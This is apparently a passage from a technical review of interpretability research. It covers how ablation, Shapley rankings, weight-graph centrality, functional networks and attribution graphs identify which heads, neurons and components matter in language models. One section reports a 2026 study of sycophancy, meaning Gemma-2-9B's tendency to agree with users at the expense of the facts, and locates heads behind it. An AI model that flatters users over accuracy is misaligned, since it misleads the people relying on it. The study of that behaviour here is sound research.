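Ranking components by their contribution can identify those that matter most when removed. The same team studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 components called experts, only some of which process each token. They used estimated Shapley values to rank the experts by their contribution to simple arithmetic, then tested the model on school-level word problems, of which it normally solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-ranked expert did about as much damage, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. Building this ranking required many interventions, whereas anyone can read weight sizes directly from the model.

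Earlier studies also tried to avoid that work. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) related the changes in a unit's weights during training to its importance, to try to make a functional test unnecessary. In 2021, Curci and colleagues used incoming strength to decide which units to delete from sparse networks during training. They removed up to 80% of the remaining weights with almost no loss of accuracy. On a dataset of particle collisions, a network cut from about 50,000 weights to 10,000 reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for one that kept them all.

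This shows that the networks could work without their low-strength units, which is useful for saving memory. The method never removed the hubs, so it didn't test whether the networks depended on them. The networks also kept training after each deletion, so the remaining units could have compensated for the deleted ones.

### A community of attention heads

The strongest support for a weight-based graph comes from attention heads. Wang built a graph of GPT-2 small's heads with 1,051 selected edges and used a standard algorithm to divide it into communities, which are groups of nodes with more links to one another than expected from their total number of links. The algorithm used only the weights and found five communities, each spanning most of the model's layers.

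One community of 30 heads contained all five of the induction heads that Wang had separately identified by their behaviour. If the communities were unrelated to what heads do, all five would land in the same community only about 0.2% of the time. This community also contained two of the three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output in the indirect object task. Ten runs of the algorithm from different random starting points gave the same result.

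Grouping heads by their weights put these heads in the same community but did not show what they do. Wang chose this community for ablation because he already knew from behaviour where the induction heads were.

To test it, he gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The tokens in the first block are unpredictable, but a model that can copy should predict the second block easily. He measured this ability as the drop in average prediction error:

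$$G = \text{loss on the first block} - \text{loss on the second block}$$

He then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and calculated how much of *G* disappeared. For comparison, he did the same with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number of heads | Copying lost | Copying lost with random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
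| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The rest of the community | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| L4H11 only | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The rest, without L4H11 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |

These results strongly support the boundary of the community, but give much less support to the ranking of single heads. L4H11, which attends to the previous token, had the strongest composition score with the keys of every induction head. Yet removing it reduced copying by only 1.9%, though this was more than the reduction from removing a random head in the same layer.

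Wang also tested a ranking of individual neurons by the sum of their squared composition scores with the five induction heads. This is closer to a test of strength. Removing the top 100 neurons reduced copying by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. The ranking identified neurons that mattered, but only when they were removed as a large group.

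Removing the community also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next token typically fell by about 40%. Some of this damage may itself be lost copying, since ordinary text contains repeated phrases. Calling the community a causal locus of copying would require tests of several other behaviours, and Wang tested neither the name-moving task nor the other four communities.

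### Heads that only ablation identified

*Gotta Catch them all*, a 2026 study of sycophancy by Jain, Yost and Abdullah, shows how wrong an observational measure can be. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the facts. The team presented 948 socially awkward situations to Google's Gemma-2-9B and used system prompts to instruct it to respond as someone who wanted harmony, someone who wanted approval or someone who feared conflict.

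The paper examines 96 heads in six layers using six measures, including how widely each head spreads its attention and how large its output is. None of the six is a centrality measure. The paper also measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions with each head in place and with it removed.

A head called L30H7 looked unremarkable on all six measures, but removing it disrupted the harmony-seeking responses 2.34 times as much as the average of the other two kinds. By contrast, the attention of L26H12 changed more than that of any other head when the model adopted a sycophantic persona, yet removing L26H12 barely affected the output. Jain and colleagues conclude that its shift in attention was a consequence of the model's state, not a cause.

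An experiment on a model trained on biological data also found no benefit from removing the top-ranked heads first. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. It ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another. The test was to predict which genes would respond when experimenters suppressed a given gene.

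| Heads removed from Geneformer | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

None of the drops from removing top-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the drop from removing 20 random heads was. Kendiukhov argues that the predictive signal is spread across the network rather than concentrated in a few "regulatory" heads.

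The choice of outcome may explain some of this. The baseline of 0.704 is also the score for predictions based on the attention in layer 13. If the ablation tests used that layer's attention too, removing heads in later layers could not have changed the score, which would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left it exactly at baseline. Attention matched known gene regulation best in the later layers, so many top-ranked heads may have been in layers too late to affect the score, whereas random heads would include many from earlier layers.

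The outcome was also a weak test of what the model has learned, because a gene's variance, which can be calculated without a model, predicted the responses with an AUC of 0.881.

### Removing the wrong thing

The results of an ablation are reliable only if the code that performs it is correct. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in existing code that is easy to make and hard to notice.

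In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by an output matrix, which also gives 768 numbers. If $z_h$ is the output of head *h* and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the matrix that applies to it, the layer adds this to the residual stream, apart from a constant:

$$a = \sum_{h=0}^{11} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

To remove head *k*, a programmer should set $z_k$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code instead set 64 of the 768 numbers in *a* to zero. Each number in *a* mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so this removed part of every head's output and left most of head *k*'s contribution.

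Huang compared the faulty and correct methods on a copying task. The model saw four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001. A researcher using the faulty code could therefore reject a good centrality ranking, or accept a bad one, without having tested any head.

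Huang measured damage using the logarithm of the probability that GPT-2 small gave the right word, rather than accuracy. The model chose the right word 99.5% of the time, but typically gave it a probability of only about 44%. Removing a head could lower this probability a lot without changing the model's first choice, and accuracy would not show that damage.

With the correct method, Huang ranked the heads separately on each half of the examples, and the two rankings closely agreed, with a correlation of 0.974. On the second half, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for other heads in the same layers.

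That is good evidence that the five heads affect copying, but not that they affect copying specifically. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds of the drop for copying. The difference between the two drops, 0.139 nats, was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). DistilGPT2 did show a significant difference (p = 0.001), so the result for GPT-2 small may not hold for other models.

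These five heads include none of the five induction heads that Wang identified in the same model. Three are in the first layer and one is in the second, where a change can affect almost everything that follows. The studies used different text and forms of ablation, so their lists need not match. But the difference shows that a head can rank among the most important for a copying task without specialising in copying.

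### What replaces the missing output

Huang set head outputs to zero, a value that the rest of the model may never have received in training. If a head's output is always close to 10 and later layers have adjusted to that, setting it to zero could do a lot of damage even though the head carries almost no information about the input. Replacing the output with its average would do very little damage.

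The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) presents averaging as a partial remedy for this problem, and Wang chose it for the same reason. Averaging a head's output keeps the constant part and removes only what varies with the input.

Zero is sometimes a more natural replacement for a unit's output than the unit's average. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) compared the two in small image classifiers. In some of the networks, the average was sometimes better in the first layer, while zero was usually better in the second. This may be because many units are often inactive, so zero is a normal output for them and their average may be a value they rarely produce.

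The difference between the two methods also affects the case for L30H7 in the sycophancy study. Jain and colleagues describe it as the most sycophancy-specific head because of a high "specificity ratio":

$$\text{specificity ratio} = \frac{\text{KL after replacing the head's output with zero}}{\text{KL after replacing it with an average}}$$

A high ratio means that replacing a head's output with an average does much less damage than replacing it with zero. This suggests that the average is a fairly good substitute for the head, but they interpret a high ratio as a sign that the head carries information an average can't replace. L30H7 had a ratio of 13 to 23 when the average came from the model's neutral responses, so its output under a sycophantic persona may not have differed much from normal in ways that affected the predictions. The finding that its removal mainly disrupted harmony-seeking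 responses doesn't depend on this ratio and is better evidence.

### Why the comparison group matters

Without a comparison group, a large effect may only show that the model is fragile. When Wang repeated his community ablation in GPT-Neo-125M, copying disappeared completely, but removing random heads from the same layers also eliminated 97.1% of it. He treats the result from this model as a caveat rather than support for his map.

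Matching heads by layer can also weaken a comparison. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including most of the heads in many layers. There weren't enough other heads to build a separate comparison group with the same number in each layer, so half of the "random" set came from the community itself. Removing that set eliminated 90.5% of copying. When Wang instead drew 443 heads from outside the community and ignored their layers, the loss was only 2.9%, against 97.1% for the community. That comparison is more informative, but some of the difference may be due to which layers the heads were in.

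### When other heads compensate

L4H11 probably seemed unimportant because other heads can compensate for its removal. Removing it reduced copying by 1.9%, and removing the 24 other heads that were not induction heads reduced it by 13.5%. If the two effects were independent, removing all 25 heads should have reduced copying by about 15%, but the reduction was 72.9%. Evidently, either L4H11 or some of the others could provide most of what the induction heads needed, but copying largely failed when both were removed.

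GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, had even more redundancy. Removing its five main induction heads reduced copying by only 4.7%. Removing the other 42 heads in their community reduced it by 75.4%, and removing all 47 reduced it by 93.4%. Someone who tested only the five heads might have concluded that induction heads contribute almost nothing to copying.

Parts that depend on one another produce the opposite pattern. In GPT-2 small, removing the induction heads causes a 60.8% loss, and removing the rest of their community causes a 72.9% loss. Together these add up to 134%, more than there was to lose. This makes sense if the induction heads need information from the other heads, because removing either group would then do most of the damage and removing the other as well would add little.

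Jain and colleagues removed pairs of heads for the same purpose, but their results are harder to interpret:

| Pair of heads | Sum of separate effects (KL) | Effect of removing both (KL) | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | The heads work together |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | The heads back each other up |

At least one of L22H10 and L22H11 must have had a separate effect of 0.0095 or more, so removing both changed the output less than removing that one alone. If they were backups, removing both should have done more damage than the separate effects suggest, as with L4H11. Neither head can depend on the other's output, because both are in the same layer. More likely, they push the model's predictions in opposite directions and partly cancel out, as h1 and h3 did in the ReLU example.

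The other pair doesn't necessarily involve cooperation either. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If two heads push a prediction equally far in the same direction, removing both doubles the change and quadruples the KL, which is twice the sum of their separate effects. The measured ratio of 0.032 to 0.018 is about 1.7, so simple addition of the two heads' effects on the prediction could explain it.

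Other heads can compensate when one is removed, so researchers also need to test removing heads in groups. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 481 million sets of five. Researchers can't test them all, so they need a way to choose which heads to remove together. Weight graphs may be more useful for this than for ranking single heads, since the communities in Wang's map revealed a group whose importance was largely hidden when its heads were removed one at a time.

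## Do the same units stay important when the input changes?

Some units stay important for almost every input, but they seem to matter for nearly everything a network does. The units that matter for one particular behaviour change with the task, and often from one example to the next. A ranking based on weights can't show these changes, because a trained network's weights are the same for every input.

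### A fixed ranking with changing effects

In epilepsy patients, the most central site kept changing over hours and days. A weight graph has the opposite problem, because its ranking stays the same even when the effects of removing units change. Consider a network with one input, *x*, and two ReLU units:

$$y = 3\,\text{ReLU}(3x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 3. The second unit's incoming weight is −1 and its outgoing weight is 1. If an edge's length is 1/|*w*|, the route through the first unit has length 0.67 and the route through the second has length 2. The first unit therefore has all the betweenness and, if we ignore signs, three times the strength of the second.

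| Input | Output | Output without the first unit | Output without the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| *x* = −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the first unit matters when *x* is positive, and only the second matters when *x* is negative. The ranking places the first unit higher, so it is wrong for every negative input. The path formula for ReLU networks in an earlier section includes a factor that switches a path on or off depending on the input, but a weight graph omits that factor.

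Averaging over inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the ranking of units by average effect depends on how often each input occurs. If 1 and −1 are equally common, removing the first unit changes the output by 4.5 on average and removing the second changes it by 0.5, which matches the ranking by weight. But if fewer than one input in ten is positive, the second unit has the larger average effect.

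### How to measure stability

Stability can mean agreement across a whole ranking or only at the top. Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau compare whole rankings. To compare only the top-ranked units, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of equal size that share half their members have a Jaccard index of only one third. The index expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. It is about 5% for two sets that each contain a random tenth of a large network's units, but only 0.05% if each contains a random thousandth.

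Rank correlation can be high even when the highest-ranked units have all changed. Suppose the top ten of 1,000 units swap places with the next ten and everything else stays the same. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is still 0.9996, although their top-ten lists share no units.

It also helps to compare changes within a task with changes between tasks. If a unit's rank changes as much between two addition problems as between an addition problem and a grammar question, the unit probably has no special connection to addition. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose a measure for each kind of change. For every example of a task, they select the top-ranked parts of the model, usually the top 10%, and call them the example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, *S*, contains every part that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. Reuse is the average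 share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Their other measure, the specificity gap, is the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses when they remove the circuits of other tasks. A gap near zero means the task's own circuit is no more important to it than the others are.

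### Hubs that recur in every text

The strongest evidence for stable hubs comes from a functional network. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden state of language models, the list of numbers that a layer produces for each token. They call each position in the list a neuron, but "coordinate" is clearer. The smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family has 896 coordinates per layer, and the largest they tested has 5,120.

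As a model reads a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, each coordinate produces a series of values, much like an electrode in a brain recording. Zheng and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of series and used it as the weight of the edge between the two coordinates. This gives a different network for each text.

They then averaged the networks over many texts and selected the 50 coordinates with the highest degree. Every pair of coordinates has a weighted edge, so "degree" here presumably means strength. In both models they tested, nearly 40 of these 50 were also hubs in every individual text, whereas two random sets of 50 from 896 coordinates would share about three. This stability is impressive, but it doesn't show whether betweenness is equally stable.

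The rest of the network does change with the text. Zheng and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to use a text's network to estimate how well the language model had predicted that text. In three small language models, the best probes explained about 90% of the variation, versus about 40% for probes that used activations. So the edges can carry a lot of information about the input even though the list of hubs barely changes.

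They also averaged the networks within each of ten academic subjects. Every pair of these averages correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another but below 0.95 with law. Averages over many texts should be more alike than networks for single texts, just as averages over an hour of brain recording were steadier than individual windows.

To test whether the hubs matter, the team set the top 1% of coordinates in a middle layer to zero at every token, which was about nine coordinates in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of four-option questions on many subjects. Removing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the coordinates with the highest activation lowered it by at least 20%, and removing the hubs instead lowered it more in every model.

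| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy drop after removing hubs | Original accuracy that would leave 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| 1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| 3B | 61.6% | 65% |
| 7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| 14B | 69.8% | 83% |

The last column is calculated by treating each drop as a proportion of the model's original accuracy. The team's results for the 1.5B model support this reading. In a separate test, removing a quarter of the coordinates, chosen for their low degree, reduced its accuracy by 11.73%, to just above 51%. On this reading, the model started at about 58%, and losing 57.5% of that leaves about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

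If the same is true of the other models, removing the hubs reduced all five to guessing. The larger models would then have lost more accuracy because they had more to lose, so their larger drops wouldn't be evidence that they depended more on their hubs.

### General damage or one behaviour?

These results show that the models depend on their hubs, but not that the hubs cause any one behaviour. To answer an MMLU question, a model has to read it, recall or work out the answer, and choose an option. Damage to any of these steps could reduce the model to guessing. The hubs may support many behaviours rather than control a particular one.

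Zheng and colleagues came closest to finding a causal locus with coordinate 894 in the 12th layer of the smallest Qwen2.5 model. They fixed individual coordinates at values from −2 to 2 and checked how often the model's answers changed. Altering coordinate 894 changed answers to science and mathematics questions 3.57 times as often as answers to social science questions.

This effect is more specific than any in the hub experiment, but the team found the coordinate through interventions rather than by its centrality. Picking one striking case from a search of many coordinates also tends to exaggerate the difference, so the ratio needs testing on new questions. The team describes this result as preliminary.

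A similar experiment also seems to have caused general damage. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied independent component analysis to the outputs of a model's MLP blocks, the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. This method from brain imaging separates mixed signals into sources that are as independent as possible. They call the neurons that contribute most to one source a "functional network", although it is a group of neurons, not a graph with edges.

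The team extracted ten template groups from one set of texts and looked for similar groups in others. In GPT-2, most templates recurred in news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. In Qwen2.5-3B, one recurred often in all four, while another appeared 64 times in code and never in the other three. In ChatGLM3-6B, the team found only 19 matches. The team suggests that functions are divided more finely in larger models, so short texts and ten groups are not enough to reveal the pattern.

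They also defined a match generously, requiring an overlap above 0.2 on a measure equivalent to the Jaccard index. Two groups of equal size can reach that by sharing just over a third of their neurons.

In GPT-2, the ten groups together made up less than 2% of the neurons, but removing them all reduced accuracy at classifying news stories from 86% to 56%. Removing a random 15% of neurons left accuracy at 85%. Some groups were more important than others. Removing one group of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 57%, while removing another of 37 left it at 85%.

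The results for Qwen2.5-3B look more like a breakdown. After the team removed the ten groups, the model scored zero on five of seven tasks and below 2% on the other two. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, which random guesses would get right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, which fits the team's observation that it could no longer generate coherent, relevant text.

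### Could a few huge activations explain the hubs?

Zheng and colleagues' hubs may partly reflect an oddity of language models called massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These values occur at a single token position, often the first, and barely change with the input. Zheng and colleagues include the first token in their correlations.

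One extreme token can dominate a correlation. Suppose two coordinates are unrelated except that both jump at the first of *t* tokens. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the sizes of the jumps, each measured in standard deviations of the coordinate's other values, the correlation is approximately

$$|\rho_{ij}| \approx \sqrt{\frac{r_i^2}{t+r_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_j^2}{t+r_j^2}}$$

In a text of 1,000 tokens, two coordinates that each jump by 100 standard deviations at the same token have a correlation of about 0.91, even if they are uncorrelated across the other 999 tokens. If one jumps by 1,000 standard deviations and the other by only 10, the correlation is still 0.30.

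Coordinates with large jumps would therefore be strongly linked to one another in every text. Only a few have massive values, but others could also become hubs if their first value is unusual compared with their normal variation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the affected token's hidden state follows a highly consistent pattern across diverse inputs. This could keep the same coordinates at the top of the list.

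Massive activations could also explain why removing the hubs does so much damage. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes them as nearly constant values that steer attention towards particular tokens. It cites earlier work in which a model could fail when these activations were removed but keep working when they were replaced with their averages. Zheng and colleagues set their hubs to zero, which can make the hubs seem more important than they are. Zeroing attention heads can have the same effect.

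Models seem to rely on these values. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to make them unnecessary by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answers. The models developed the same kind of first-token outlier inside the new channel.

A single coordinate can also control whether massive activations appear. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in six models from four families, a particular MLP block produces the massive activations when one coordinate of its input passes a certain level. Altering that coordinate could affect much of the model's later processing even if the coordinate has no special role in any one task.

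Some evidence suggests that hubs are not simply the coordinates with the largest values. Zheng and colleagues did less damage by removing the coordinates with the highest activation than by removing hubs. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that process both images and text, the top 1% of neurons by total absolute correlation recurred across samples more consistently than the top 1% by activation.

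Neither result rules out the first-token explanation. Correlation depends on the size of a jump relative to a coordinate's normal variation, so a coordinate with small values can still become a hub. A better test would recalculate the network without the first token, check whether the same hubs remain, and replace the hubs' values with their averages instead of zeros.

Shared input can also create misleading hubs. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built a functional network of attention heads. Heads in the same layer all read from the same residual stream, and the study found that this inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude, much as a shared reference electrode makes brain signals look synchronised. Li, Han and colleagues corrected for this by removing the part of each head's activity that was predictable from the size of the stream. Zheng and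 colleagues used uncorrected correlations.

### Large components and single neurons

Whether important parts stay the same also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani tested six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, on five language models, with 1,000 examples per task. They ranked parts by their estimated causal effect on the answer, not by centrality. For each example, they made a slightly altered version with a different answer. The estimate for part *i* is roughly

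$$\text{score}_i = \left(h_i^{\text{original}} - h_i^{\text{altered}}\right) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the part's activation and *m* measures the model's preference for the right answer. The derivative shows how quickly that preference changes when the activation changes. This is much faster than intervening on every part in turn, but it's an approximation. The team used two versions, EAP-IG and RelP, which calculate the second factor differently.

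| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse with EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse with RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

The important heads and blocks were mostly the same across examples of a task, but the important neurons were mostly different. Still, neuron reuse of 4% is more than chance would produce. If neurons were selected at random for each example, none would appear in half of the 1,000 examples, so reuse would be zero.

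The important heads and blocks also stayed much the same when the task changed. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with RelP. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, and removing a task's own circuit did much more damage than removing another's.

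The reuse of large components is high partly because there were few to choose from. The Gemma 2 2B model has 234 heads and blocks, so each example's circuit contains about 23. Only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks, yet these made up more than 90% of the model's task circuits with EAP-IG. Nearly every MLP block was therefore in the circuit for any task, so the circuit could not change much between tasks.

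The choice of method affected which heads and blocks were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits that two methods produced for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A stable ranking may therefore reflect the scoring method as much as the model.

### Neurons for different kinds of task

In larger models, which neurons are important depends heavily on the kind of task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They divided the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, because different networks in the human brain support each one. They scored neurons similarly to Li and Subramani, but averaged over a whole task before selecting the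 top 0.1%.

The sets of top neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks of the same kind and by 3.0% for two tasks of different kinds. If these are Jaccard indices, tasks of the same kind shared a little under a quarter of their top neurons, and tasks of different kinds shared about 6%. Both figures are far above chance, so some neurons matter for very different tasks, but most of the top neurons change even between similar tasks.

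The team then took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from altered inputs, and measured the accuracy of the model on another task:

| Source of the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
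| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Damaging the language neurons mostly caused grammatical errors and left reasoning intact, while damaging the physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. These different errors are much better evidence of specific effects than a drop on one general test. The results were similar whether the team replaced activations with zeros or averages, so the removal method doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

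The effect is less uniform than the overall figure of 25.9% suggests. Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and about two-thirds of the pairs of tasks of the same kind. Some of these tasks are very similar, such as addition written in digits and in words. If each of the four kinds of task counted equally, the average loss would be about 19%.

Vocabulary could also make tasks of the same kind look alike, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. The team checked this with GPT-2, which could represent such words but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Checks on prompt similarity also suggested that vocabulary was not the whole explanation.

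The team ranked neurons by their average effect over a task, so even if the ranking for a task is stable, the important neurons may differ between examples.

### Groups that matter for one kind of prediction

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found groups of neurons that work together in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, without choosing tasks first. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's effect on the next-token prediction and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They drew an edge between two neurons if both were in the top five for the same prompts much more often than expected from their individual frequencies. A standard algorithm then divided this graph into communities.

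The team tested the communities on new prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. A community had to pass three tests for a prompt, all of which could cover just some of the layers it spans:

- Removing the community changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers also changes it substantially.
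- Keeping the community while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers preserves the prediction (a divergence of at most 0.2).

The second test matters because a community would pass the third very easily if the layers were unimportant for that prompt.

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When the team kept only these six and four general-purpose neurons, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

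The community is also specific to prompts ending in "an", which made up 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the tests. But its importance varied among prompts with this ending. Removing it had little effect on common expressions such as "to give you an", where the model presumably has other ways to predict "example".

No single neuron in the group is essential. The team started with the six neurons and the four general-purpose ones, then removed members on prompts where the community had passed the tests:

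| Members of the "an" community kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| All except those two and a third | 2.20 |
| The strongest only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

In one community, the strongest neuron can produce most of the effect alone, but the other neurons can replace it. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

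The team also found 17 "always on" neurons, each listed as important for more than 20% of prompts. It did not assign them to any community but kept them active in the tests. So the communities preserved predictions together with a few neurons that matter for many kinds of input.

These communities explain only part of what the model does. At least one community passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. On 3.3% of prompts, one community passed across at least 12 layers. The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons or on groups that the method missed.

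### A new graph for every prompt

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) studied an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. They scored each filter's importance for a single image by how much of the prediction flowed through it as a blank image gradually turned into the real one. Removing an average of 3.7 top-scoring filters was enough to change the classification. Most of the important filters differed between images, but a few, such as one that responded to glare, mattered for images with different labels.

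Attribution graphs extend this idea to the links between parts. For each prompt, researchers build a new graph of how the parts of a language model contributed to its prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains one common method. Researchers first train a substitute for each MLP block, called a transcoder, which reproduces the block's output using a large set of features. Most features are zero for any given input, and each should respond to just one concept.

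The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the features active on that prompt and the possible next tokens. An edge's weight is how much one node directly increases the value of another. These weights are exact only if the model's attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale its activations stay as they were on that prompt. The graph therefore shows causal effects under those conditions, but not why the attention heads attended where they did.

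The same step can recur across prompts even when the nodes change. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model has to work out that the state is Texas, then name its capital, Austin. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tested 100 prompts of this type on Gemma-2-2B and found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Setting the group's activity to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely. But the place changes with the prompt, so the features for Texas can be crucial in one graph and absent from another.

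A feature can also be active without mattering much. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. They found features that represented the planned word before the model produced it. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely when "an" was correct, but had almost no effect when "a" was correct, even though the graphs for the two cases contained roughly equal numbers of planning features. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features matter more for "an" because the model otherwise tends to choose the more common "a".

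Even small changes in wording can affect which nodes appear in an attribution graph. Because a single prompt gives noisy results, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines results from several phrasings of the same fact and discards features that change in opposite directions for different phrasings. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared graphs for 97 entities, using five phrasings for each. Features in early layers recurred 1.4 to 3.0 times as much as those in late layers, which suggests that early features are more general and late ones depend more on the entity.

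There is also evidence that different prompts share a core of important features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined graphs that trace how a model represents concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts per concept. The outer parts of the graphs differed between prompts, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random features. Some of this difference is built into the comparison, because a feature that rarely appears can't be a good predictor.

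One way to look for hubs that stay important across inputs is to merge the graphs from many prompts and rank the nodes. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) did this using PageRank and incoming degree. Each node in its merged graphs is a token at a particular layer. Some nodes, such as the full stop at layer 22, appeared in all four datasets, while others were specific to one dataset or to arithmetic.

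In Qwen3-0.6B, silencing a single node from the top ten by PageRank changed 58% of the model's answers on average, compared with 38% for a node from the next ten. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 28% and 25%. PageRank therefore gave some indication of a node's effect, at least in the smaller model, but a comparison with random nodes would be more informative.

The most influential node in Qwen3-0.6B was the space character at layer 27, which changed 97% of answers. Silencing "the" at layer 20 made the model switch from English to Chinese partway through an answer about the human body. Spaces and the word "the" occur in almost any English text, so merging graphs tends to favour nodes like these. A high rank in a merged graph may therefore indicate general importance rather than involvement in a particular task.
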